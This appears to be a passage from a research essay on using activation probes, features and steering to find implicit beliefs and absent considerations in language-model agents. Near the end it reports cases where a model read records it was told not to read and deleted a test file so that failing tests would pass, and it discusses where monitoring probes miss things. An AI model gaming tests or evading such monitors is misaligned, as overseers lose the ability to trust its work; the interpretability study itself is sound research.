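Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the teams knew they were looking for something worrying, and the training data contained documents about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents as the investigators. Agents that could read descriptions of the activations found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and they could succeed without the training data. Working without that data is closer to investigating the database agent, whose habits may come from thousands of unremarkable examples.

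### Beliefs that training never states

Slocum's documents stated the false claim outright. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used training text that hardly ever stated the belief. They studied six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they trained ten open-weight models on about 343 short reactions that a person with that belief might have to everyday events. At most 1.2% of these reactions contained words that named the belief.

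The test was a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six possible replies to each of 96 situations. A model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest average probability per token. The analysis covered only kinds of question that the training had left out, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

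The training also changed how models responded to factual questions, although nothing in the training text concerned such questions. Models trained on "incapable" reactions and those trained on "capable" reactions got about equally many right when they had to answer. But when they could say "I don't know", the "incapable" models did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" models on questions that both had answered correctly.

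Wu and colleagues then looked for the belief inside the network. They estimated a direction from 12 questions of the kind used in training and added it to the activations of models without that training. At the most effective settings, this produced 30% to 60% of the shift that training caused. A developer who knew which direction to look for could therefore have found part of the belief without asking the model about itself.

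Established self-report questionnaires did worse. The models' scores showed whether the trained belief was positive or negative, but not whether it concerned worth, relationships or competence. An evaluator who used only these questionnaires would have noticed the model's negative outlook but missed the belief that made it withhold correct answers.

This is one of the closest experimental parallels to a purely implicit belief, though there are reasons to hesitate to call it a belief. The effect depended little on the situation. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how probable each reply was after a neutral introduction, only 6.1 points of the shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B, and this remainder was not specific to the trained belief. The model may have become more likely to produce certain statements in general. They also did not test how the models responded to evidence against the belief,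 so we cannot say whether the trained belief behaves like an assumption.

### Looking for an alternative that is not there

All these experiments look for something present in the network. If the database agent's assumption amounted only to the absence of any representation of a live database, a probe could find only that absence.

A probe also gives a score for any text, so one trained to distinguish live databases from copies would score even a recipe. A score in the middle could mean that the model is unsure whether a database is live or a copy, or that the question doesn't come up in its activations. Researchers would therefore need two probes, one for whether the question has come up and one for the model's answer. They could train the first on transcripts that raise the question and similar ones that don't, with equal numbers of live databases and copies in each group.

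| The agent's state | "Has the question come up?" | "Live or copy?" | Effect of removing the "copy" representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It considered the question and decided on a copy | Yes | Copy | It may check |
| It represents the database as a copy without considering the question | No | Copy | It may check |
| It represents nothing about the matter | No | A number with no meaning | None |

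The second row is a purely implicit belief supported by something in the network, while the third is an assumption with no such support. The readings alone would not distinguish them, since a meaningless number can fall on the "copy" side by chance, so the last column is needed as well. But an agent that acts the same whether or not the data are live would also show no effect, and researchers would have to rule that out by examining its behaviour.

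The last two rows both require a reliable "no" from the first probe, which depends on how often the probe misses something that is there. Suppose there is a 50% prior probability that the agent considered live data, and the probe gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases in which the agent did not. If the probe detects 80% of the cases in which the agent did, a negative reading lowers the probability from 50% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.475), or about 17%. If the probe detects only 30%, the probability falls to about 42%, and the investigator learns very little from the reading.

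To estimate the detection rate, researchers need cases in which they know the alternative was present. They could mention live data in the agent's context and check whether the probe responds at the moment of the delete command. This would probably overestimate the detection rate, because a possibility stated in the text may be easier to detect than one the model generated itself. A fairer test would be to resample the agent's continuations, find those in which it raises the possibility by itself, and check whether the probe had responded shortly before.

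Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview contains an inference from absence. The model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. Anthropic broke the model's activations down into features, which are recurring patterns that researchers can label. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, so Anthropic concluded that it had probably read the records by accident. Features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. This shows that the method could detect them in this transcript, which makes their earlier absence stronger evidence.

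In another case from the same card, an investigator using only the features would have missed signs that the model was thinking about a grader. The model had to make some failing tests pass, and it deleted a different test file that its changes had broken. It wrote nothing about being graded. The tool that describes activations reported thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no feature for graders. Anthropic thinks its set of features may have been too small to include one.

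Where researchers measure can mislead them in the same way. In Heidari and colleagues' largest model, the probe did no better than chance in the middle layers when they measured at the last token, but it separated tests from real use in those layers when they averaged over all the tokens. A search for an absent alternative would have to cover many layers and tokens, and every additional measurement adds to the risk of false alarms. All of these probes also test for a single direction, and a network could represent the alternative in a more complicated way.

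Steering could provide a different kind of evidence. If the agent never considered that the data might be live, adding the direction for that question, without favouring either answer, should lead it to check, as a bare mention would. Unlike a sentence in the context, the added direction gives the agent nothing to read as a hint. But it might make the agent cautious about everything, so researchers would have to compare it with directions for unrelated dangers, such as a power cut. So far this experiment is only a proposal.

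Even with a perfect instrument, researchers would find that almost every possible consideration is absent from the network. A missing representation of live databases matters only because considering them would have changed the agent's command. To establish that, researchers have to find out what the agent does when live databases come up.
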